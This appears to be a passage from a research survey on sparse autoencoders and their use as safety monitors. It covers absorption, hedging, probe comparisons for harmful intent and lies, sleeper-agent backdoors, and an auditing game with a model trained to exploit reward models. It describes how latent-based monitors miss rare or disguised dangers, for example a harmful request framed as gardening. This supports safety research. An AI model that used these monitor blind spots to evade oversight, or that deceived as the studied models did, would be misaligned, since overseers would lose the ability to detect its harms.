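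### Does absorption grow with width?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, revised the first-letter measure to include partial absorption. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, they calculate how much of the letter's direction the main latents add to the reconstruction, M, and how much all other latents add, A. The score is

A / (A + M)

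or zero if the main latents already account for the whole direction. If the main latents add 3 units and the others add 1, the score is 0.25. This version works at every layer, whereas the original could not be used in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, after the model has copied the letter to another position. However, its settings count every latent that adds to the letter's direction, however slightly. Part of the score may therefore come from chance overlaps between directions.

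The team trained seven types of dictionary with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with width in all of them, though only slightly in the Matryoshka type. Absorption also increased with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents. But wider dictionaries scored better on reconstruction and on how well a language model could describe their latents, so a researcher who chose a width by those two scores would end up with more absorption.

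These results agree with the prediction that a wider dictionary creates more gaps. The test counts each word in the vocabulary once, however common it is, so the score should rise as more words get their own latents. It doesn't show whether common words absorb before rare ones, and it covers only spelling. The team trained all its own dictionaries on the same 500 million tokens, so wider ones had fewer tokens per latent, which could have affected the trend. Chanin's later audit of these benchmarks didn't test the absorption measure.

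### When a concept splits

Widening a dictionary can also split one latent into several narrower ones. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, separate latents represented words starting with capital "L" and lowercase "l". Splitting does less harm than absorption because the pieces are easy to recognise, and a monitor that uses both latents detects the whole concept. In absorption, the general latent looks complete but has exceptions that are missing from its label.

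To tell feature splitting from absorption, "A is for Absorption" trained classifiers on one latent, then two, then three. Adding the second "L" latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while adding another latent for an unsplit letter raised it by less than 0.01. The paper treated any rise above 0.03 as a split and counted all the latents in the split as main latents before measuring absorption.

Splitting doesn't prove that the network has the finer concepts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with two underlying features, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. A wide dictionary may therefore divide a concept simply because more latents allow a closer fit.

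### When one latent mixes several concepts

When a narrow dictionary has only one latent for two related features, training tends to mix them instead of representing one of them accurately. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced this mixing to the reconstruction error, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption.

A dictionary with a single latent shows why. Suppose it has a general feature and a special case to represent, with frequencies p and q as before. The latent uses one direction of length one for both detection and reconstruction, tilted by an angle θ from w₁ towards w₂. The average squared error is

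(p − q)·sin²θ + q·(1 − sin 2θ)

A small tilt makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the general feature occurs alone and better when both occur. The second effect is larger at first, and the error is lowest when

tan 2θ = 2q/(p − q)

With p = 0.25 and q = 0.05, θ is about 13 degrees, and the latent's component along w₂ is 0.24 times its component along w₁. Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary on data with these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter.

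In the deception example, q is a hundredth of p, and the tilt is only about half a degree. The special form barely changes the general latent, which fires for every kind of deception, including faked test results. The monitor raises an alarm for faked results but can't distinguish them from other lies.

If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one can include a negative component of the other, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this. For example, a "nerve agent" latent with a negative "gardening" component would fire more weakly on a request about nerve agents disguised as a gardening question, and might fail to flag it.

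To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the team added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training it, and compared it with a copy trained without the extra latents. If the old latents had mixed in concepts that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new ones. The shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it was above the level expected by chance even at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to an HTML attribute that often links to style sheets.

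### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few of them can fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active at once. A dictionary that also used an average of 11 active latents learned every feature correctly. With an average of only five, every latent mixed in parts of other features, and the mixing was worst in latents for common features. With 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

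With five active latents, the trained dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, made from the true features, had an error of 4.88. When a dictionary can't use a separate latent for every active feature, mixing features lets it partly reconstruct those it would otherwise leave out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum in this case, so training moves away from it. In a smaller test, they started training from the correct solution and allowed 1.8 active latents instead of the true 2, and the latents still became mixed.

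The effect can also last. A dictionary that started with too few active latents didn't fully recover when the number later changed to 11, but one that started with too many did.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a language model. Dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B did best on more than 100 classification tasks with around 200 active latents. Many public dictionaries use fewer than 100. But the first-letter latents were most accurate with 25 to 100, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests. The best number may also differ between latents. At 750 active latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents fired too often and others too rarely. So a number that suits the common concepts in a benchmark may not suit a rare one.

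### Which of these failures merge concepts?

The table compares what would happen to the special form of deception in each case.

| Failure | General latent on the special form | Does it merge the concepts? | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | No single general latent; one of the narrower latents fires | No | A wider dictionary |
| Absorption | Silent or weak | No, the special form still has its own latent | A wider dictionary or fewer active latents |
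| Hedging | Fires | Yes, if one latent represents both | A narrower dictionary |
| Too few active latents | Too strong or too weak, depending on correlations | Partly, since each latent contains parts of others | An even lower limit on active latents |

Absorption combines two directions in one latent, but that latent fires only on the special form of deception, so the dictionary can still distinguish this form from other kinds. However, the dictionary no longer marks the special form as deception.

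Shi and colleagues note that even a mixed latent describes the network correctly if the network itself has merged the features. A probe can help to check whether it has.

### Can the loss support a general and a specific latent together?

A researcher might hope that better optimisation would remove absorption. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that any optimum of the usual loss must satisfy, even if the encoder is perfect. One of them concerns pairs of latents. Let c be the cosine between the directions of latents i and j, and let

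x = (zⱼ − mean of zⱼ) / mean of zⱼ

Let i be the general latent and j the specific one. At an optimum, −c must lie within the range of values that x takes on inputs where i is silent. If j fires only when i does, j is also silent on all these inputs, so x is always −1 there. Then c must be 1, which means the two latents have the same direction. Two distinct latents in a strict hierarchy therefore can't both belong to an optimal dictionary. Splitting and absorption avoid this conflict by making the latents fire on separate inputs.

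Dorrell tested this on a dictionary for GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents, no pair violated the condition on the kind of web text used to train the dictionary. Violations appeared when it processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code, and most of them were hierarchies. But the condition excludes only strict hierarchies, since by the formula a single input on which the specific latent fires without the general one is enough to satisfy it. A dictionary can also satisfy the condition and have a great deal of absorption, so passing the test doesn't show that a general latent is complete.

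The theory also predicts that splitting continues as dictionaries grow. If two latents with directions d₁ and d₂ fire with strengths z₁ and z₂ on an input, a single latent pointing along their combined output, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, could reconstruct the input equally well. Its strength would be the length of that sum, which is less than z₁ + z₂ unless d₁ and d₂ point the same way. So with unlimited latents, the loss is lowest when every distinct direction in the data has its own latent, and a general latent for deception is no longer needed. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but it shows that extra width doesn't lead to a complete set of general and specific concepts under this loss.

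### What nested dictionaries reduce and what they cost

Matryoshka dictionaries change the loss so that the first few latents must rebuild the activation by themselves, as must each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. The total loss is the sum of the losses for all these groups.

This discourages absorption if the general latent belongs to an inner group and the specific latent doesn't. In the earlier proof, an inner group with only the general latent reconstructs w₁ + w₂ as (1 − δ)w₁. Absorption then adds qδ² to the inner group's average error and lowers the sparsity penalty by λqδ in each of the two groups. The sum of error and penalty is lowest at δ = λ, so absorption almost disappears when λ is small. Because q multiplies both the added error and the reduction in penalty, the protection doesn't weaken as the specific concept becomes rarer.

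In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption in the usual range of active latents. They rebuilt activations slightly less accurately than the best alternatives, and above about 200 active latents they often had no advantage on the benchmark's tests. All the other types also had less absorption than the standard ReLU dictionary. Gated dictionaries rebuilt activations better than p-annealing dictionaries but had more absorption, so better reconstruction didn't guarantee less absorption.

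Nesting also increases hedging, because each inner group is a very narrow dictionary. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, an inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary.

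For Gemma 2 2B, they used groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inwards. With a factor of about 0.75, the dictionary detected labelled concepts better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries, and absorption stayed low. It also scored better on how cleanly latents separate concepts, but Chanin's audit later recommended against using that score and one other. The team doesn't expect a single set of weights to balance hedging and absorption for every concept.

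The protection also depends on the general concept being common enough to get a latent in an inner group. If the frequency rule from Claude applies to each group, deception, at one in 1,000 tokens, would probably have a latent in the group of 2,048. But in a wider dictionary with a million latents, where the next largest group had 8,192, a latent for nerve agents in general, at one in 100,000 tokens, would probably appear only in the outermost group, along with the latent for a particular agent at one in 500,000. Absorption between the two would then lower the loss, as it does in an ordinary dictionary, because no smaller group would have to rebuild the general concept without the specific latent.

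## What happens when dictionaries are tested on harmful intent, deception and hidden objectives?

Most of the evidence for absorption and hedging comes from artificial data and spelling tasks, but several teams have tested dictionaries on harmful requests and lies in working language models. The most informative tests also fit a linear probe to the same activations to check whether the network itself represents the concept.

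### Harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries could detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if it included a jailbreak (wording that gets round safety training) and the model complied. The team trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with different jailbreaks. Some harmless requests looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

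On the new requests, a linear probe on the raw activations had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and failed even on the training requests. A probe that combined about 20 latents fitted the training requests but did worse than the linear probe on the new ones. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chats closed only about half the gap.

The network therefore represented harmful intent clearly. The dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also kept most of that information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction lost only 0.002 in AUROC on requests like those in training, but 0.048 on the new ones.

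A loss of 0.048 in AUROC would matter for monitoring. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful requests wrongly flags about 0.3 percent of harmless ones at an AUROC of 0.999, and about 24 percent at 0.951. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, only about 3 percent of the requests flagged by even the better probe are harmful.

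Rarity in the dictionary's training data could explain part of the gap. The original dictionaries were trained on pretraining text instead of the model's own conversations, and fine-tuning on such conversations helped. But the team also added the probes' training requests to the fine-tuning data, repeating them different numbers of times, and this made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against rarity as the main cause, because the fine-tuning was short and the measurements were noisy.

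Harmful intent may instead be a combination of many features, such as danger, violence and signs of a jailbreak. A linear probe can add these together, but a few latents can't cover them all. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the dictionaries may have lacked some of these features, or may have represented accidental patterns in the training requests just as well as the real signal.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not support sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. On this view, the test is weak evidence about whether a dictionary is complete. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, answered that a small gap between the two kinds of probe would have been acceptable, but a large one implied that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts. The linear probe had already shown that the information was in the network,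 so their disagreement is about the dictionary.

### Few labels, or few examples in the dictionary's data?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary's ready-made concepts can make up for a shortage of labelled examples. They used 113 classification tasks and dictionaries with up to about a million latents. They varied the number of labelled examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from ordinary probes alone and then from both ordinary and dictionary-based probes. Including the dictionary-based probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting.

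These experiments made labels scarce without changing the dictionaries, and many of the tasks concerned everyday subjects, such as basketball players and happy tweets. The results are good evidence that a dictionary doesn't compensate for a lack of labels, but they provide little evidence about whether it has latents for rare concepts.

Some individual latents failed for other reasons. One identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations and did not fire at all on the French phrase. An English test would have overstated how widely it worked. Another latent identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

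Researchers at OpenAI had more success with dictionaries. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used GPT-4o's activations to look for harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages. Their dictionary had about 512,000 latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text and 7.7 billion tokens of chats, none chosen for these tasks. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each passage, then trained a probe on the latents that differed most between the two classes. This probe did better than probes on the raw activations.

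Taking the highest activation across a long passage helps when a single violent sentence appears early and barely affects the activations at the last token. Part of the advantage may therefore come from using the whole passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same approach, dictionary-based probes won on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent. Their win rate fell to 8.7 percent once ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use.

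When there is computing power to spare, Tillman and Mossing recommend instead asking the model about the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and probing the activations that follow the question. They chose harassment and violence partly because these categories had many examples, so it remains unclear whether the dictionary would also have helped with a rare harm.

### Lies

Deception is harder for both methods to detect. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They compared the raw activations of one layer of Gemma 2 27B with a dictionary of 131,072 latents.

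To estimate the best possible score, they also asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained new probes on the activations at that point. They trained these probes on half of the examples of each kind of lie and tested them on the other half. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Latents | Raw, trained on the same kind | Latents, trained on the same kind |
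|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, made on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The dictionary preserved nearly all of what the probes could use, so it can't be the main reason for the poor scores. The network contained information that separated lies from honest answers of the same kind, but probes trained on other kinds of lie had not learned to use it. The higher scores don't prove that the network has a separate feature for each kind of lie, because a probe trained and tested on similar examples can use any regular difference between the lies and the honest answers, including tone.

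In another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the probe scored only 0.14 on denials of dangerous knowledge, much worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would have given 0.86, so the information was present but pointed the opposite way from the direction the probe had learned. This result is hard to explain if deception is a single direction that crowding has weakened.

The choice of layer mattered too. In the same Mistral model, the score on the model's false claims about itself rose from 0.76 a fifth of the way through the network to 0.84 two thirds of the way through. Between the same two layers, the score on wrong answers about dangerous subjects fell from 0.64 to 0.31. A dictionary trained on one layer could therefore work for one kind of lie and miss another.

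#### Latents labelled as deception

The latents that did not fire in *The Secret Agenda* are harder to interpret, because the study did not fit a linear probe to the same activations. Each of its 38 models received a prepared transcript of a game in which the model secretly led one side and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. Every model lied at least once. One Gemma latent, labelled as secrecy in interactions, did fire reliably, which suggests that searching for latents by label was part of the problem. The models may also represent a lie told as a normal move in a game differently from betrayal or political falsehoods.

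The team then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning more than 100 deception-related latents down or up. None of these attempts worked, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Steering has sometimes affected honesty in other models. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had. After they strongly activated a latent for internal conflict, it replied that it still remembered the word. The latent's label didn't mention lying, so a search for "deception" might have missed it.

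*The Secret Agenda* also reports a more favourable result from 149 prompts about insider trading. Even without labels, the latents' overall pattern of activity separated responses that made the trade from refusals. However, the latents that differed most between the two groups concerned financial transactions, securities regulation, quantity fields and code for executing trades. They may have detected that a response placed an order, whether or not the response was dishonest.

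### Backdoored models

Linear probes have worked well on backdoors that researchers inserted themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a secret cue appears. MacDiarmid's team built a probe without any examples of the cue, using the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated misbehaviour from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

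These networks clearly represented something closely tied to the misbehaviour. But their training included many examples of it, so the result may not extend to a backdoor learned from a few hundred poisoned documents.

Dictionaries can also contain latents for the topic of backdoors. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on discussions of backdoors in computer code and on pictures of hidden cameras and recording devices. It seems to represent hidden access in general. It may not fire on the trigger of a particular backdoor, which could be an ordinary date or a meaningless phrase.

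### A dictionary trained on dangerous subjects

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, treat safety as a rare subject in ordinary text. They trained dictionaries of 20,480 latents for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. To find relevant latents, they compared queries that contained a concept with versions rewritten to leave it out. They catalogued 1,758 safety-related latents across all the layers studied.

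The number of identifiable safety latents depended strongly on how many latents could be active at once. At one point in the network, it rose from 366 with 20 active latents to 1,160 with 200, then fell to 264 with 1,000 and zero with 2,000. Reconstruction kept improving over the whole range, so a researcher who chose the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error would have picked the one with no identifiable safety latents.

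A latent could enter the catalogue if more than 75 percent of the queries on which it fired contained the concept, and if it fired on more than 20 percent of the queries containing the concept. This is a sensible standard for a list of narrow concepts, but a monitor that relied on one such latent could miss most cases. For example, the model confidently identified one well-known site as a source of adult content, yet three latents that responded to other pornographic sites barely fired on its address.

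A request about selling a child produced a different failure. In English, latents for sexual exploitation fired and the model refused. In Hindi, the same latents fired weakly or not at all, and the model gave a harmful answer. Because the model also failed to refuse, the network itself probably represented the danger less well in Hindi.

Weng and colleagues argue that rarity explains why the number of safety latents peaks and then falls. They say safety takes up a small part of the space of meanings, so it receives fewer latents as the latents spread further apart. Their experiment on the real model doesn't test this, because the four subjects were common in the dictionary's training data. They simulated rarity in a toy model by giving safety examples a weight of 0.1 in the loss. But they kept this weight fixed while the number of active latents changed, so the simulation can't show how rarity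 affects the number of safety latents.

### Searching for an unknown problem

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that dictionaries are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. The reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so a dictionary has no natural advantage in detecting a known concept. But it can supply a list of candidate concepts, which a probe can't.

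An unreliable latent is also less harmful in this kind of search, because researchers can check the idea it suggests without using the latent again, for example by labelling texts directly. Peng and colleagues cite a study that used a dictionary to learn which qualities human raters preferred in chatbot responses. It found that raters often preferred toxic responses, a problem the researchers had not needed to specify beforehand. Smith and colleagues noticed from their latents that only the harmless requests in an early version of their training data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks.

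The closest test on a hidden objective is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

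The game shows that a dictionary can help an audit succeed, but not that the audit needed one. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, had also done well at a task where dictionaries had seemed the best method. The objective also wasn't rare in the training data, which included many synthetic documents about the flaws the model was meant to exploit.

The argument for discovery is weaker for very rare dangers, because researchers can check a suspicious latent but can't notice that a concept has no latent. The frequency rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet implies that the rarest concepts are the least likely to have one.

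Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from a different problem, in which the concept is known but no labelled data can isolate it. For example, a model might answer with what it computes to be true or with what it predicts the user believes. If the two always agree in the available data, a probe can't learn to tell them apart, but a person might recognise a separate latent for each. If the dictionary has such latents, they could help detect lies that nobody has yet caught.

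### Was rarity the cause?

The table compares the main tests. None of them measured how often the concept occurred in the dictionary's training data.

| Test | Concept | Presence in the dictionary's data | Result with latents | Linear probe on the same activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | Unmeasured; some versions included the probe's training requests | Worse than the probe on new requests | AUROC of 0.999 |
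| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied concepts | Unmeasured | No consistent gain | Usually as good or better |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment and violence | Unmeasured; no data chosen for the task | Better than the probe | Succeeded, but less well |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Four kinds of lie | Unmeasured | AUROC of 0.31 to 0.67 | AUROC of 0.35 to 0.67 |
| *The Secret Agenda* | Lies in a game | Unmeasured | Most latents labelled as deception were silent | No comparison |
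| Weng and colleagues | Four dangerous subjects | Common by design | Up to 1,160 latents at one point in the network | No comparison |

Only the test of harmful intent clearly shows a safety concept that the network represented well but the dictionary's latents captured poorly, and adding relevant requests to the dictionary's training data did not help. The interim report on Qwen1.5, discussed earlier, is better evidence that training data can matter, but the chats and web text it compared differ in many ways besides how often they contain refusals.

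Dictionaries can also fail for reasons other than rarity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that, on artificial data, three of four modern types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. A missing latent for a nerve agent is therefore evidence of a frequency effect only if the same dictionary has latents for similar but more common chemicals.

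No test in the table kept the model fixed and varied only how often a dangerous concept appeared in the dictionary's training data. None of them varied the number of poisoned documents behind a backdoor and then compared a probe with a dictionary, either. The rarest dangerous concepts are also the hardest to test this way, because researchers need enough labelled examples to show that a probe can find them.

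## Can other data or other training objectives recover rare concepts?

If a latent needs about 1,000 examples and its concept appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary has to train on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. It also needs about a billion alive latents, according to the frequency rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary of that size has about 8 trillion weights, more than a thousand times as many as a 7-billion-parameter language model. Computation grows roughly with weights times tokens, so training the dictionary would take over a thousand times as much computation as training such a model on the same text. Researchers could avoid some of this computation because few latents fire on each token, but the encoder still has to score every latent. The estimate also covers only one layer.

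Changing the dictionary's training text takes far fewer resources. If researchers mix 1,000 passages that each mention the concept once into 10 million tokens, the concept appears once per 10,000 tokens, and a dictionary with about 10,000 alive latents has a reasonable chance of including it. The extra text only makes the concept more frequent in the dictionary's training data, so it can't recover a concept that the network never learned.

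### Adding text about a known danger

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to recover concepts related to biological weapons by changing the dictionary's training data. The 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons, and the most relevant ones responded to resources for making things like bombs and recreational drugs. The team then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data. In the new dictionary, the latent that best predicted harmful biology requests responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to the dispersal of viral particles.

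Claude did not change, so the original dictionary had missed information present in the network. But the post does not give the number of latents or the amount of synthetic text needed. A latent for pathogen modification may also combine several directions that Claude uses separately, since dictionaries can form such combinations if they are common enough in the training text.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a small seed set of text, retrieved similar passages from a large text collection, and trained a general dictionary further on them. They call the result a specialised sparse autoencoder. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then used that text to adapt a dictionary of 16,384 latents for the small language model Gemma 2B.

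Keyword retrieval found passages that shared words with the seed. Dense retrieval used another network to turn each passage into a vector and chose the passages whose vectors were most similar to the seed's. Dictionaries trained on text from dense retrieval reconstructed activations better, especially on physics questions in a different format from the seed. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on text similar to it but worsened them on the questions in the different format.

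The team tested coverage of rare concepts by listing the ten tokens that each latent's direction promoted most, then calculating what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The dictionary trained on retrieved text covered a much higher share of rare tokens than one trained further on general web text, and a similar test on toxic text gave the same result. This evidence is indirect, because a latent can promote a word without firing reliably when the concept appears.

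A second experiment tested whether the new latents were useful. The team trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then removed latents tied to gender and tested the classifier on all four combinations of profession and gender. The table gives its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Dictionary | General | Specialised |
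|---|---|---|
| Full width | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full width, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut to an eighth of its width | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Cut to an eighth, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The team retrieved 8 million tokens using just five biographies as a seed. The specialised dictionary helped most when the general one had lost most of its latents. However, gender is a common concept, and the team used labelled biographies from all four groups to decide which latents to remove. The experiment supports matching the training text to the task, but it doesn't test whether the method recovers a rare danger that nobody has labelled.

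### Giving more weight to large errors

Even within a chosen subject, some concepts are much rarer than others. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average of the losses L₁, L₂, …, L_N in a batch. Tilted risk minimisation replaces the average with

(1/t) · log[ (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(t·Lᵢ) ]

When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Taking the gradient shows why, because example i now has the weight

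exp(t·Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·Lⱼ)

Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens, and the one token with a rare concept has a loss of 2 while all the others have a loss of 1. The rare token gets 0.02 percent of the total weight under ordinary training and 84 percent with t = 10.

The formula gives more weight to poorly reconstructed examples, which aren't always the rare ones. If a missing concept raises a token's loss by only 0.01, a tilt of 10 raises the token's weight by just 10 percent. A much larger tilt would raise it more, but would raise the weight of a garbled web page with a higher loss even more. The natural-gradient method of Vafaii and colleagues avoids this problem by correcting for frequency directly. Neither method can help with batches that don't contain the concept, so tilting works best on text that researchers have already selected.

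In a small test on children's stories, a dictionary of 64 latents trained with a very large tilt had a lower maximum error, and its errors on rare tokens were smaller and varied less, but its average error was slightly higher. For physics, Muhamed and colleagues report that more tilt shifted coverage towards rare tokens. But they scaled each dictionary's curve to end at 100 percent, so the curves show how each dictionary's coverage divides between common and rare tokens, not how many rare tokens it covers.

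Tilting also produced latents that activate more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading precision for recall, and suggest treating strong activations of latents linked to rare concepts as a signal for further investigation. That could work for a first screening if someone is able to check the false alarms.

### Specialising without losing the general dictionary

Researchers can also train a dictionary on one subject from the start. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers to train dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models. These dictionaries explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than general dictionaries of similar width. Some of their latents responded to infectious mononucleosis or to the hair cells of the ear, while example latents from a general dictionary responded to words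 such as "often" and "used".

The general dictionaries' errors were also easier to predict from the activations with a linear map, which suggests that these dictionaries had missed directions a sparse autoencoder could have learned. But a dictionary trained only on medicine has little use outside that field, and medical text is more plentiful than text about most dangerous subjects.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, froze the general dictionary, which turns an activation h into a reconstruction ĥ. They then trained a small second dictionary on text from one field to predict the remaining error, h − ĥ. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

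With 1,024 extra latents, the explained variance for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry and from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian text. It changed by less than 1 percent on general text. Training the whole original dictionary on United Nations debates instead gave a score of 0.85 on the debates, compared with 0.77 for the two-part method, but lowered the score on general text from 0.72 to 0.52.

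Freezing the first dictionary also prevents new latents from making an existing "deception" latent stop firing, because that latent's encoder doesn't change. Widening an ordinary dictionary can cause this problem, called absorption, and Matryoshka dictionaries only reduce it. Absorption can still occur among the second dictionary's own latents. Koriagin and colleagues did not test whether the second dictionary represented particular rare concepts.

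The random starting weights also affect which concepts get a latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the latents of TopK dictionaries, which keep only the strongest latents, varied more between runs than those of ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. A small specialised dictionary needs little compute, so it can be trained several times, which would give a rare concept more chances to appear.

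### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can also look only for what fine-tuning changed. A concept that is one of millions in the whole model may be one of a few that became new or stronger. This kind of comparison is called model diffing, and one of its main tools is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that gives each latent two directions:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

ĥ′ = b′ + z₁d₁′ + z₂d₂′ + …

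The first line reconstructs the original model's activation, and the second reconstructs the fine-tuned model's. Both use the same firing strengths zᵢ. If dᵢ is close to zero but dᵢ′ is not, latent i seems to represent something that fine-tuning added.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this inference often fails. Early crosscoders used the sparsity penalty λ·zᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖), which can make an old concept look new in two ways:

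- **Complete shrinkage.** The penalty removes weak contributions. By the earlier calculation for a single latent, a concept with a strength below λ/2 in the original model gets a direction of length zero there, even though the model represents it.
- **Latent decoupling.** One shared latent has the same penalty as two separate latents that always fire together, one for each model. The crosscoder may therefore learn the pair, and the half that belongs to the fine-tuned model looks new.

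Their crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model. When the team measured how well these latents could explain the base model's activations, most turned out not to be exclusive. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which doesn't use this penalty, largely avoided both problems. It found latents for false statements by the user, for questions about the model's own experiences and for several kinds of refusal.

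Over full responses, the part of the activations that even the improved crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the crosscoder's latents did. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now fires in different situations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports good results from a simpler method, training a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the base and chat models' activations.

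Shi and colleagues describe another artefact, in which exclusive and shared latents fire at different rates. In a toy model with known features, this gap appeared when 1,024 latents represented 700 features and disappeared when 4,096 latents represented 450 features. The gap can therefore come from having too few latents rather than from a real difference between models.

#### Rare changes are still easy to miss

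Crosscoders have the same frequency problem as other dictionaries, because a change that affects few tokens barely affects the average loss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss for the change itself:

‖(h′ − h) − Σᵢ zᵢ(dᵢ′ − dᵢ)‖²

The sum includes only latents reserved for differences, so the shared latents can't explain the change. The team also had both versions of the model respond to general prompts, then trained on those responses so that the differences would appear more often.

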